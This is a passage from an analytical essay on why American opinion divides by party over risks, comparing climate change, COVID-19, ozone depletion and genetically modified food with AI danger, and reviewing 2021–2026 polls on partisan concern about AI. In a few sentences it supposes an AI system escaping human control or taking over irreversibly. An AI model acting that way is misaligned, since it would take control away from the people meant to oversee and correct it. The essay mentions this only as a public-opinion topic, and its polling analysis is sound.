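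These surveys contradict one prediction from Zaller's model, that attentive voters should divide first. Among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, the gap between strong partisans grew from 1 point to 20. Among those who said they knew more, it grew only from 9 to 11. Krosnick and colleagues think that people with weak opinions looked to leaders they trusted, while the rest had already made up their minds. By 2010 the pattern had reversed. Guber found Democrats and Republicans furthest apart among people who said they understood the issue well. In McCright and Dunlap's data from 2001 to 2010, 36% of conservatives who claimed to understand global warming very well thought it had begun, compared with 46% of other conservatives. Perhaps a short, loud dispute sways people who know little about an issue, but years of disagreement have more effect on those who follow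 it.

Climate change drew less attention after Kyoto. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, links members' attention to the issue with news stories and outside events. President George W. Bush's administration challenged climate science, Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and Gore shared a Nobel Prize the next year. The parties' leaders still partly agreed in 2008, when John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, promised a cap on emissions. McCright and Dunlap write that by the 2010 elections, skepticism about climate change had become a requirement for Republican candidates.

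### Organized denial or Democratic messengers

McCright and Dunlap blame an organized campaign. On their account, conservative foundations and think tanks, partly funded by oil and coal companies, set out in the early 1990s to persuade Americans that climate change was not a problem. They promoted a few dissenting scientists, and reporters who equated fairness with equal space for both sides gave those scientists far more attention than their evidence deserved. When Republicans won Congress in 1994, the dissenters gained allies who could hold hearings. In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap call the conservative movement's opposition a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

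There is strong evidence that this campaign existed, but the evidence that it moved voters is more indirect. The ten Gallup polls that McCright and Dunlap analyzed show that Democrats and Republicans diverged between 2001 and 2010, even after adjustment for education, income, religion and other traits. But Gallup did not ask people what they had heard from think tanks, and we would expect any sustained disagreement between leaders to produce this kind of divergence.

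Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tried to measure the messages themselves. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one from 1986 to 2014. They used software to count possible causes of skepticism in news coverage, including signals from politicians of each party. Skepticism followed the signals of party leaders, especially Democratic ones, including among Republicans. They call this a backlash. If Gore says that the planet is in danger, a Republican who distrusts Gore may conclude that it isn't. To check that such signals can cause doubt rather than merely accompany it, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online.

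Democratic leaders talk most about climate when they are trying to pass a law or a treaty, which is also when opponents are busiest. If Republican doubt rises in such a quarter, it is hard to tell from the news data whether Republicans were reacting to the Democrats or to the advertisements and radio programs that answered them. Counting messages may also understate the campaign's influence if its messages were more persuasive. Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which presents an essay by Merkley and Stecula and a reply to it, includes the argument that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who can't speak without caveats.

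The two accounts could both be true, because a campaign could work mainly on politicians and donors, and voters could then learn from the politicians which side was theirs. Both are more plausible than an explanation based on conservative values alone. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which conservatives often reject the scientific consensus. Among conservatives, following the news was one of the strongest predictors of doubt about climate change, but it did not predict whether they accepted evolution. Doubts about evolution seem to come from outside politics, presumably from church and family.

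Guber found that by 2010 the parties had also divided, though less widely, over air pollution, toxic waste in soil and the loss of rainforests, which had not attracted campaigns as large as those on climate. Part of the climate gap therefore reflects a wider separation of the parties, but only part, because the gap on global warming was also larger than the gap on any other national problem Gallup listed that year, including unemployment, terrorism and health care.

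### COVID-19 took weeks

The partisan gap in climate opinion took about a decade to grow from nothing to very wide, but a gap over COVID-19 was there almost from the start. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, surveyed 3,000 American adults from March 20 to 23, 2020, about two months after the first confirmed US case and a week after President Donald Trump declared a national emergency. The survey covered 38 things people might have done, feared or wanted from the government. The partisan differences in what people reported doing, adjusted for age, income, education, state and several other traits, were as follows.

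| Reported behavior | All respondents | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Washed hands more | 86% | 9 points |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 points |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 points |
| Sought information about the virus | 55% | 19 points |
| Self-quarantined | 36% | 12 points |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 points |

For most of these behaviors, party mattered more than income or education. The main exception was changing travel plans, where income made the larger difference, about 15 points between families earning $150,000 and those earning $50,000. When Gadarian and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of each of the 38 answers, party was selected most often.

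A single survey can't show when the gap began, and the researchers do not call party the cause. Some people may also have reported the behavior they thought suited their side. But Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, found the gap in smartphone movements as well as in 13,334 survey responses, and it lasted until their data ended in February 2021. It did not close even among people at high risk of dying from the disease. *Prevention is political*, which used a nationally representative sample, links party to how much danger people saw for themselves and for others. So a deadly, well-reported threat close to home did not bring the parties together over the following ten months.

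The March figures are still far from those for climate, and the parties differed mostly in degree. Overall, 77% of people were avoiding gatherings, with a gap of 12 points between the parties, so large majorities of both must have been doing it. Democrats were more in favor of canceling public events and of paid sick leave, but Gadarian and colleagues found no party difference over restricting domestic travel or letting state governments take the lead.

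Values do not easily explain which party worried more. While Barack Obama was president, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about Ebola but less willing to be vaccinated against swine flu, according to earlier research cited by Gadarian and colleagues. In early 2020, when a Republican president was comparing COVID-19 to seasonal flu, Republicans were less worried than Democrats. Which party holds the presidency when a danger arises may affect each party's concern more than the kind of danger does.

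### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of the most successful environmental agreements, had the support of Ronald Reagan, a president who disliked environmental regulation. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland had argued that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. The American government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

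By 1986 DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had come to support international limits on them. CFCs made up only a few percent of its sales, and it had the laboratories to develop replacements. American companies also feared that Congress would restrict them but not their European rivals, so a treaty suited them better. Full substitutes were not yet on sale, but chemists had a good idea of what they would be, and limits on CFCs would create a market for them. The remedy cost the public very little, and a new refrigerator would look the same and keep food just as cold.

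The evidence was also easy to picture. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and satellite images soon showed a "hole" on the evening news. Most people already understood the danger of skin cancer. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, though strong confirmation followed within months. Reagan's officials disagreed about the treaty, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan sided with those who wanted strong limits, and the Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0.

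The ozone treaty benefited from good timing as well as from cheap substitutes and a cooperative industry. Guber's figures show that hardly any environmental problem divided ordinary Democrats and Republicans in 1990. Perhaps almost any environmental treaty with a popular president behind it could have passed then.

Later events help separate the two explanations. In 1995, after the parties had begun to fight over climate science, some House Republicans attacked ozone science too. Tom DeLay, one of their leaders, tried to repeal the ban on CFCs but failed, and by then industry had largely moved to substitutes. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, to approve the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which reduces the use of a later generation of cooling gases because they warm the climate. A Democratic president had put forward this climate treaty, but American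 manufacturers had substitutes ready and wanted it approved. A cheap remedy that industry supports can therefore still win votes from both parties, though no longer unanimous support.

### Genetically modified food

American arguments over genetically modified food suggest that a risk can stay out of party politics even when business fights the remedy, unlike in the ozone case. In 2012, seed and food companies spent over $40 million opposing a California ballot measure to require labels on such food, and voters narrowly rejected it. Yet polls in the 2010s repeatedly found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to think the food unsafe. In 2016, Congress passed a national labeling law with votes from both parties.

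Genetically modified food never became a party question. The industry had supporters in both parties, especially in farming states, and no presidential candidate made the subject a cause. Some critics distrusted large corporations and others distrusted tampering with nature, and neither feeling belongs to one party. Labeling the food also costs shoppers almost nothing. Nanotechnology also stayed nonpartisan, but it caused hardly any public dispute, so genetically modified food is the harder test of whether a dispute over technology has to become partisan.

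A risk can divide allied governments without dividing the American parties, as genetically modified food did. Both parties contained many worried people and many unworried ones. Americans never reached a shared recognition of danger, however, and most scientists thought the approved products were as safe as other food. European countries blocked new approvals for several years starting in the late 1990s, and the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the European Union at the World Trade Organization in response.

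### The same climate, different politics

Climate change has not split people by ideology everywhere, so nothing about the issue itself seems to force the split. According to the American Institute of Physics, opinion in other industrialized countries resembled American opinion until the late 1990s, after which worry grew more strongly in most of them. In 2018 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 25 countries and found that conservative views went with climate skepticism more strongly and consistently in the United States than in the other 24, in most of which the link was weak. Tesler also uses differences between countries to argue that conservatives doubt global warming more where leaders give them ideological reasons to.

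British politics shows that parties can agree on climate change and later divide over it. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, warned the United Nations about climate change in 1989. In 2008 only a handful of members of Parliament opposed a law that bound the country to cut its emissions. In 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal that law, after years of growing attention to the costs of meeting its targets.

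The nature of the risk can still affect how sharply parties divide. Australia and Canada, which export large amounts of fossil fuel, have had fiercer party fights over climate than most of Europe. The physical danger crosses borders, but the cost of addressing it and the groups that would pay differ from country to country.

### Where AI danger falls among these cases

The table sets the four American cases beside AI danger. "Opponents" means organized opponents of the remedy.

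| Risk | Cost of the remedy | Opponents | Who spoke first | Visibility of harm | Party split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High, and felt in fuel and power bills | Strong, lasting | Scientists, then mostly Democrats | Gradual, easy to dispute | Yes, over about a decade |
| COVID-19 | Very high and immediate | Scattered at first | Health officials, with a Republican president playing it down | High | Yes, within weeks |
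| Ozone depletion | Low | Strong at first, then gone | Scientists, then officials of a Republican government | Moderate, with striking images | No |
| Genetically modified food | Low | Strong | Consumer and environmental groups | Very low | No |
| AI danger | Low for testing, high for a long pause | Mixed | Scientists and company heads | Low for loss of control | Not settled by these factors |

Four cases are too few to prove a theory, but they are enough to cast doubt on a simple one. The visibility of the harm doesn't explain the split, since the parties divided over COVID-19, where the harm was visible, but not over genetically modified food, where any harm was invisible. Organized opposition doesn't explain it either, because opponents fought food labels without splitting the parties. Two factors do fit all four American cases. The parties divided where the remedy was expensive for ordinary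 people and where leading politicians took opposite sides. Because these factors went together each time, the comparison can't show which mattered more. COVID-19 vaccines are some evidence that the leaders did. The vaccines were free and came out of a program that Trump had started, yet Republicans were considerably less likely to take them. By then the parties had been arguing about the disease for most of a year, and a free remedy did not undo that division.

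How much a remedy for AI danger would burden people depends on what the remedy turns out to be. Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that AI safety and climate change both lack political will more than technical solutions. He quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the AI problem. If that is right, AI danger is closer to the ozone problem, because companies could adopt the remedy without their customers noticing much. If only a long halt to AI development would work, it is closer to climate change, although a halt would take away future benefits rather than things people already have. Voters resent a higher fuel bill more readily than the absence of a product they have never used, but investors and people who hope that AI will cure their illness would feel the loss sooner.

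The climate analogy fits AI worst on the position of industry. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on the danger of their product. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their warning makes it harder to tell voters that the danger is a left-wing invention. But DuPont mattered in the ozone case because it accepted limits, not because it admitted a risk, and AI companies can admit the danger while their lobbyists resist a particular law.

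The first warnings about AI came mostly from researchers, and no single party was identified with them. Climate change lacked this advantage, because Gore became its most famous messenger and environmentalism had been associated with the left for decades before most people heard of global warming. If Merkley and Stecula are right, the advantage will last only until one party's leaders become the main people voicing concern about AI. The most likely remedies also resemble those that American conservatives have disliked before. McCright and Dunlap stress that conservatives saw a binding climate treaty as a threat to both free markets and national sovereignty, and a treaty to limit AI would raise the same objections.

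The danger of an AI system escaping control is less visible than the ozone hole was. A serious accident might make it more visible, but people might still disagree about how much to fear it, as they did with COVID-19 even while watching the disease spread.

AI also differs from climate change in two ways that involve time. A country that acts on climate twenty years late can still prevent some of the damage, whereas a takeover by AI systems might be impossible to correct. Public opinion on climate also took about a decade to divide, and politicians had several chances to act during that time. If AI becomes dangerous as quickly as some researchers expect, COVID-19 in the early spring of 2020 is the more useful precedent, because a party gap was already measurable within two months of the first American case.

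## What American polls show about party and fear of AI

Early polls don't support Kahan's view, which implies that conservatives would dismiss AI danger sooner than liberals, with or without prompting from politicians. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. At first, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), which counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. The share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 people, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned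 than excited.

This shift didn't show in the national average, which went from 52% in 2023 to 51% and then 50% while the parties moved in opposite directions. The average was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks these answers down by age but not by party. Over the year, concern rose by eight points among adults under 30 and fell by five among those aged 50 to 64. The average again stayed steady while groups within it moved, so it can't show whether the parties were still level.

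Someone can tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited about AI because she is sick of chatbots, or expects to lose her job to one, without ever having thought about AI escaping human control. The polling company YouGov has asked a question closer to AI danger, which is whether people are concerned that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Now 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

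The 2023 figures are evidence against Kahan's theory. Conservatives are only a rough stand-in for his hierarchical individualists, but if values alone could divide people over AI danger, some gap should have appeared by then. A later split fits Zaller's model better, provided the parties' leaders had begun to disagree in the meantime. The change came entirely from liberals, since conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023. The comparison leaves out moderates, so the gap between all Democrats and all Republicans is probably smaller than 17 points.

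### Gaps that depend on the question

By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans on some questions. In a survey for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Only 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly.

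These gaps of 24 and 22 points are too wide to be sampling error. For a July poll of 1,165 people, AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. The margin for the difference between the two groups is √(5.4² + 6.0²), or about 8 points. In the larger September poll, it would be roughly 6. A gap of four or five points in either poll could therefore be sampling error.

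Most Republicans are still at least somewhat concerned about AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey of 1,397 adults, reported in March 2026 that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, a gap of 21 points. Another 40% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were somewhat concerned, which brings the totals to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points. Many of the Republicans who did not call AI's risks "very serious" in September may likewise have thought them fairly serious.

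The gap between the parties also depends on what the question is about. Among the same 1,397 people, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a gap of 7 points, which is about the size of the margin of error. But 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a gap of 29 points.

Another pair of surveys also found majorities of both parties in agreement, with a larger majority among Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In the first survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, rising to 80% and 58% in the second. Less than a tenth of either party thought it had done too much,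 so the Republicans who disagreed were mostly content with the current level of regulation.

The gap between the parties nearly disappears when pollsters ask what the rules should be. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks. A market research company recruited the respondents to fill quotas for age, sex, race and region, so they were not a random sample. But the difference in wording offers a simple explanation for the smaller gap. Quinnipiac and Annenberg ask people to grade the government, which in 2026 is led by a Republican president. Republicans who want strict rules may be reluctant to say that Donald Trump has failed to provide them, but they can say what should happen without criticizing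 him.

The table lists these results by the size of the gap. They come from different questions and samples, so their order does not show a trend.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, July 2026 | 62% | 57% | 5 |
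| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
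| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 88% | 59% | 29 |

More than half of Republicans gave the worried answer in every row except the Pew row, where exactly half did, and the row about "very serious" risks. When a law needs votes from both parties, the share of Republicans who are worried matters more than the gap between the parties.

### Agreement on aims

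The parties agree most about the government's goals for AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal. Labow reports that the shares were similar in both parties, as they were for protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties were about 22 points apart on whether AI is moving too fast, but they were close on human control, the goal that bears most directly on AI danger.

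It is easy to agree that people should stay in control of AI when a question mentions no trade-off, so some pollsters include one. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for caution in every group, though Democrats favored it more than Republicans did. In a May 2026 poll (Fox News, 2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first, although the parties disagreed about working with other countries.

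*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll by Quinnipiac University, found that 86% of Americans favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support this broad has to include most Republicans. If three in ten adults are Republicans, and all of the 14% who did not support the standards were Republicans, then 53% of Republicans (16 of every 30) still supported them. The real figure must be higher, since some of those 14% were surely Democrats or independents.

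In the same poll, 30% thought that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Moderate measures therefore have much more support than a pause. The American state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed agreed about AI until someone proposed a strong measure, and voters might also divide over strong measures. None of these polls tested support for a particular law while opponents were paying for advertisements against it.

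### Whether the parties fear the same thing

Quinnipiac also found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. If three in ten adults are Republicans, as assumed above, anywhere from 10% to 100% of Republicans could share that concern, a much wider range than the 86% figure allowed. In the March poll, which asked about concern over AI in general, Republicans were only two points below the national figure. If the September concern was spread the same way, about seven in ten Republicans shared it, but the mention of human survival may have divided people differently.

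People who fear for human survival may also disagree about where the threat comes from. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own. Either could be AI danger, but someone who fears misuse might be satisfied with limits on who may use a powerful system, while someone who fears the system itself would want limits on building it.

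Democrats and Republicans differ mostly in their worries about narrower harms. In June and July, Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers asked about AI's likely effect over ten years on six areas of life. The parties were furthest apart on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm, and on jobs, where 66% and 50% did. They were closest on privacy and on children's safety online, where the gap was nine points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a similar split in the AP-NORC poll in September, with Democrats caring more about limiting environmental damage and Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with countries like China.

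Some of the extra Democratic alarm about AI's "risks" or its speed may therefore be alarm about power plants and layoffs. Annenberg did not ask about loss of human control, so its figures can't show how much of the difference this explains. An analysis of October 2025 data by Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies how people reason, also supports this interpretation. It found no statistically significant effect of people's politics on their overall concern about AI, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. But worries about power plants and layoffs can't explain the whole gap, because liberals are also more worried than conservatives when YouGov asks specifically about the end of humanity.

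Many people hold several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and then brought up *The Terminator*. A pollster who asked him whether AI was developing too fast couldn't tell from his answer which fear was behind it.

The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI and found that respondents supported policies such as an emergency "kill switch" whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Like the unanimous vote in Idaho, this is further evidence that action does not need shared recognition. Engagious also told respondents that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Message tests are only a rough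 guide to the whole country, but this result gives less reason to hope that industry warnings will keep AI danger from looking like a left-wing cause. Many conservatives may suspect the companies of boasting, as Carl did.

### The party in the White House

Republicans worried more about Ebola under Barack Obama, and Democrats worried more about COVID-19 under Trump. If opinion on AI works the same way, part of the present gap would close, or reverse, under a Democratic president. Pew has asked the same two questions about confidence before and after Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, from a February survey of 5,119 adults.

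| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats were in 2024, and 13 points less doubtful in 2026. Democrats may have lost confidence for a reason other than party loyalty, since Trump has opposed slowing AI down and this gives anyone who wants stricter rules reason to trust the government less. But that doesn't explain the Republican shift well, because Republicans became more confident even though most of them also want strict regulation, according to the Rutgers survey.

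A 12-point gap between the parties has opened in views of the companies, where there was practically none before, even though the companies, unlike the White House, did not change hands in January 2025. Rutgers researchers found an even larger reversal in attitudes to AI itself. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall share had barely moved. Many people seem to have changed their minds about the technology as well as about the officials who oversee it.

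Poll questions that mention a politician make it harder to tell what people think of AI, because the answers mix views of AI with views of the politician. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump, 73% of Democrats said better and 68% of Republicans said worse. Still, 24% of all respondents expected no difference, a larger share than on any of the seven other subjects in the survey, which included the economy, immigration and health care. AI regulation was a partisan issue by then, but less so than the subjects the parties had fought over for years.

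Trust seems to depend on which party holds the White House, but it is less clear that fear does. Republican concern in Pew's series fell after 2023, as it would if people relaxed when their own party took power. Democratic concern, however, rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. The public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause of that rise. Conservatives were also about as concerned about AI ending humanity under Trump as they had been under Joe Biden.

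### Beside the climate gap

The widest of these AI gaps is slightly more than half the 54-point gap between the parties in Gallup's latest figures on whether global warming has begun. The gaps of 22 to 29 points on AI's speed, seriousness and regulation are more like the climate gap of the early or middle 2000s. The comparison is loose because Gallup asks about a fact, whereas calling a risk "very serious" partly reflects how strongly someone feels.

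The more important difference between global warming and AI is the level of Republican concern. Fewer than three in ten Republicans accept that warming has begun, but 54% think AI development is too fast and 58% think the government has done too little about it. More than half of Republicans would broadly sympathize with a Republican senator who wanted to restrain AI.

The speed of the change is less reassuring. In YouGov's surveys about the end of humanity, conservatives were 3 points more worried than liberals in 2023 and are now 17 points less worried, a swing of 20 points in about three years. The climate gap swung by 12 points in its first three years, from 1998 to 2001. Some of that difference may arise because YouGov compared ideological groups, which usually stand further apart than parties. Two surveys also can't show whether the gap is still growing. But the figures give no reason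 to expect opinion on AI to divide as slowly as opinion on climate did.

### How firmly people hold these views

Small differences in wording can create a false trend. Quinnipiac found 80% of Americans concerned in March and 73% in September, but this doesn't show that concern fell, because the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Opinion may have stood still, but the two results are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC reported hardly anyone without a view. Some pollsters also count independents who lean towards a party among its supporters and others don't, which can change the party gap even if nobody changes their mind.

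Mentioning AI by name might itself divide people. When YouGov asked about the possibility that an unspecified "technology" would cause the end of the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. That 9-point gap is narrower than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on AI. But one survey divides people by party and the other by ideology, so it would take an experiment with both wordings to show whether mentioning AI widens the gap.

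A more serious limit on all these polls is that few Americans treat AI as an important political issue. In a July 2026 survey that Puck (2026) published, 2% named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% put it in their top two, compared with 45% for the cost of living. Only 6% chose climate change, so an issue can divide the parties deeply without being a priority for many people in either.

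Fear of extinction does not make people rank AI much higher. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and included it. Roughly two thirds of the voters who ranked AI that highly therefore did not think extinction likely, and must have had other reasons.

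The title is a little unfair to these voters. Someone who thinks extinction is likely in a hundred years, or who sees no way to prevent it, may reasonably tell a pollster that the price of food is more urgent. Theusch said of AI that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". But a politician who ignores such people will lose few votes by doing so. People who rarely think about a subject are also the most likely to adopt the views of leaders they trust, at least at first, as happened with global warming in 1997.

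Their answers aren't random, though. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and used a correlation to measure how closely the two sets of answers matched. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. It was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, so views of AI's effect were about as stable as people's reports of their own behavior.

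Opposition to building data centers nearby rose sharply in both parties over those four months, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, without widening the gap between them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, most opponents of a local data center cited the cost of electricity, which people in both parties pay.

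## The signals American politicians, donors and companies send about AI

If Zaller is right, American opinion on AI will divide further when leading Democrats and Republicans send their followers opposite messages about it. So far the messages have been mixed. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown that the heads of several AI companies had just asked for. Two days later, one of his former advisers and a left-wing senator appeared at the same event to demand more human control over AI.

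### How "AI safety" came to sound left-wing

Researchers began using the phrase "AI safety" around 2014, when they worried that an advanced system might develop aims hostile to humanity. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how the phrase came to cover much more. Specialists in ethics warned that software for police, lenders and employers could discriminate by race or sex. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added "guardrails" meant to stop chatbots from producing lies, bias and hate speech. Some went too far, so that an image generator instructed not to show only white people might draw America's founding fathers as Black.

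By the spring of 2024, many people on the right saw such pictures as proof that AI companies were "woke". Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, led an effort to make "safety" mean removing these guardrails. That summer, Republicans promised in their platform to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on the technology. But the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 he signed another order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

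A rule that bore on AI danger was therefore removed partly because it was in the same document as rules about bias and went by the same name. But there is little sign that the dispute made conservatives less afraid, since their worry about AI ending humanity has hardly changed since 2023. The dispute was mostly about what chatbots should say, and Musk was poorly placed to lead conservatives in dismissing AI danger because he had warned about it for years.

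### The president rejects a slowdown

Trump spoke more directly about AI danger in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. As Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Trump responded the next day that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but named no rules.

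Trump gave his followers two reasons to oppose a slowdown. Those who believe that the warnings describe "things that won't happen" do not recognize the danger at all, while those who worry mainly about China may recognize it and still think that losing the race would be worse. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies also dismissed the company heads' concerns as overblown or self-serving, a suspicion Carl also had.

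On September 29, Trump met technology executives at the White House, including Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes a voluntary safety agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. People who had heard Amodei and Musk ask for a slowdown two weeks earlier could now see them meeting with a president who had refused one.

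The same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. If only Republicans adopt the term, people would reveal their party by what they call the technology, before saying anything about its dangers.

Most Republican voters had not adopted Trump's position when he first took it, according to *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16.

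| Question in *Trump and AI* (2026) | Republicans' answers |
|---|---|
| Trump's performance as president | 77% approve, 23% disapprove |
| Trump's handling of AI policy | 40% approve, 18% disapprove, 42% not sure |
| Their own priority for AI | 73% safety, 18% innovation |
| What they think Trump puts first | 42% innovation, 28% safety |

In a poll taken only two or three days after Trump's remarks in Ireland, fewer than half of Republicans knew that he put innovation first, and more than a quarter believed the opposite. His message had therefore not yet reached many of the people it might persuade, and the poll was too early to show what effect repeating it would have.

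Some later figures fit the idea that Trump reassured his supporters. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 39% unfavorably in a survey from October 1 to 5, compared with 47% and 48% a month earlier. But Republican views in October were almost the same as in December 2025, so the alarm of early September may have faded on its own. Most Americans had also heard little or nothing about the White House meeting or the new name. And people can like AI as a product while still fearing what a future system might do.

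### Sanders and Bannon at one event

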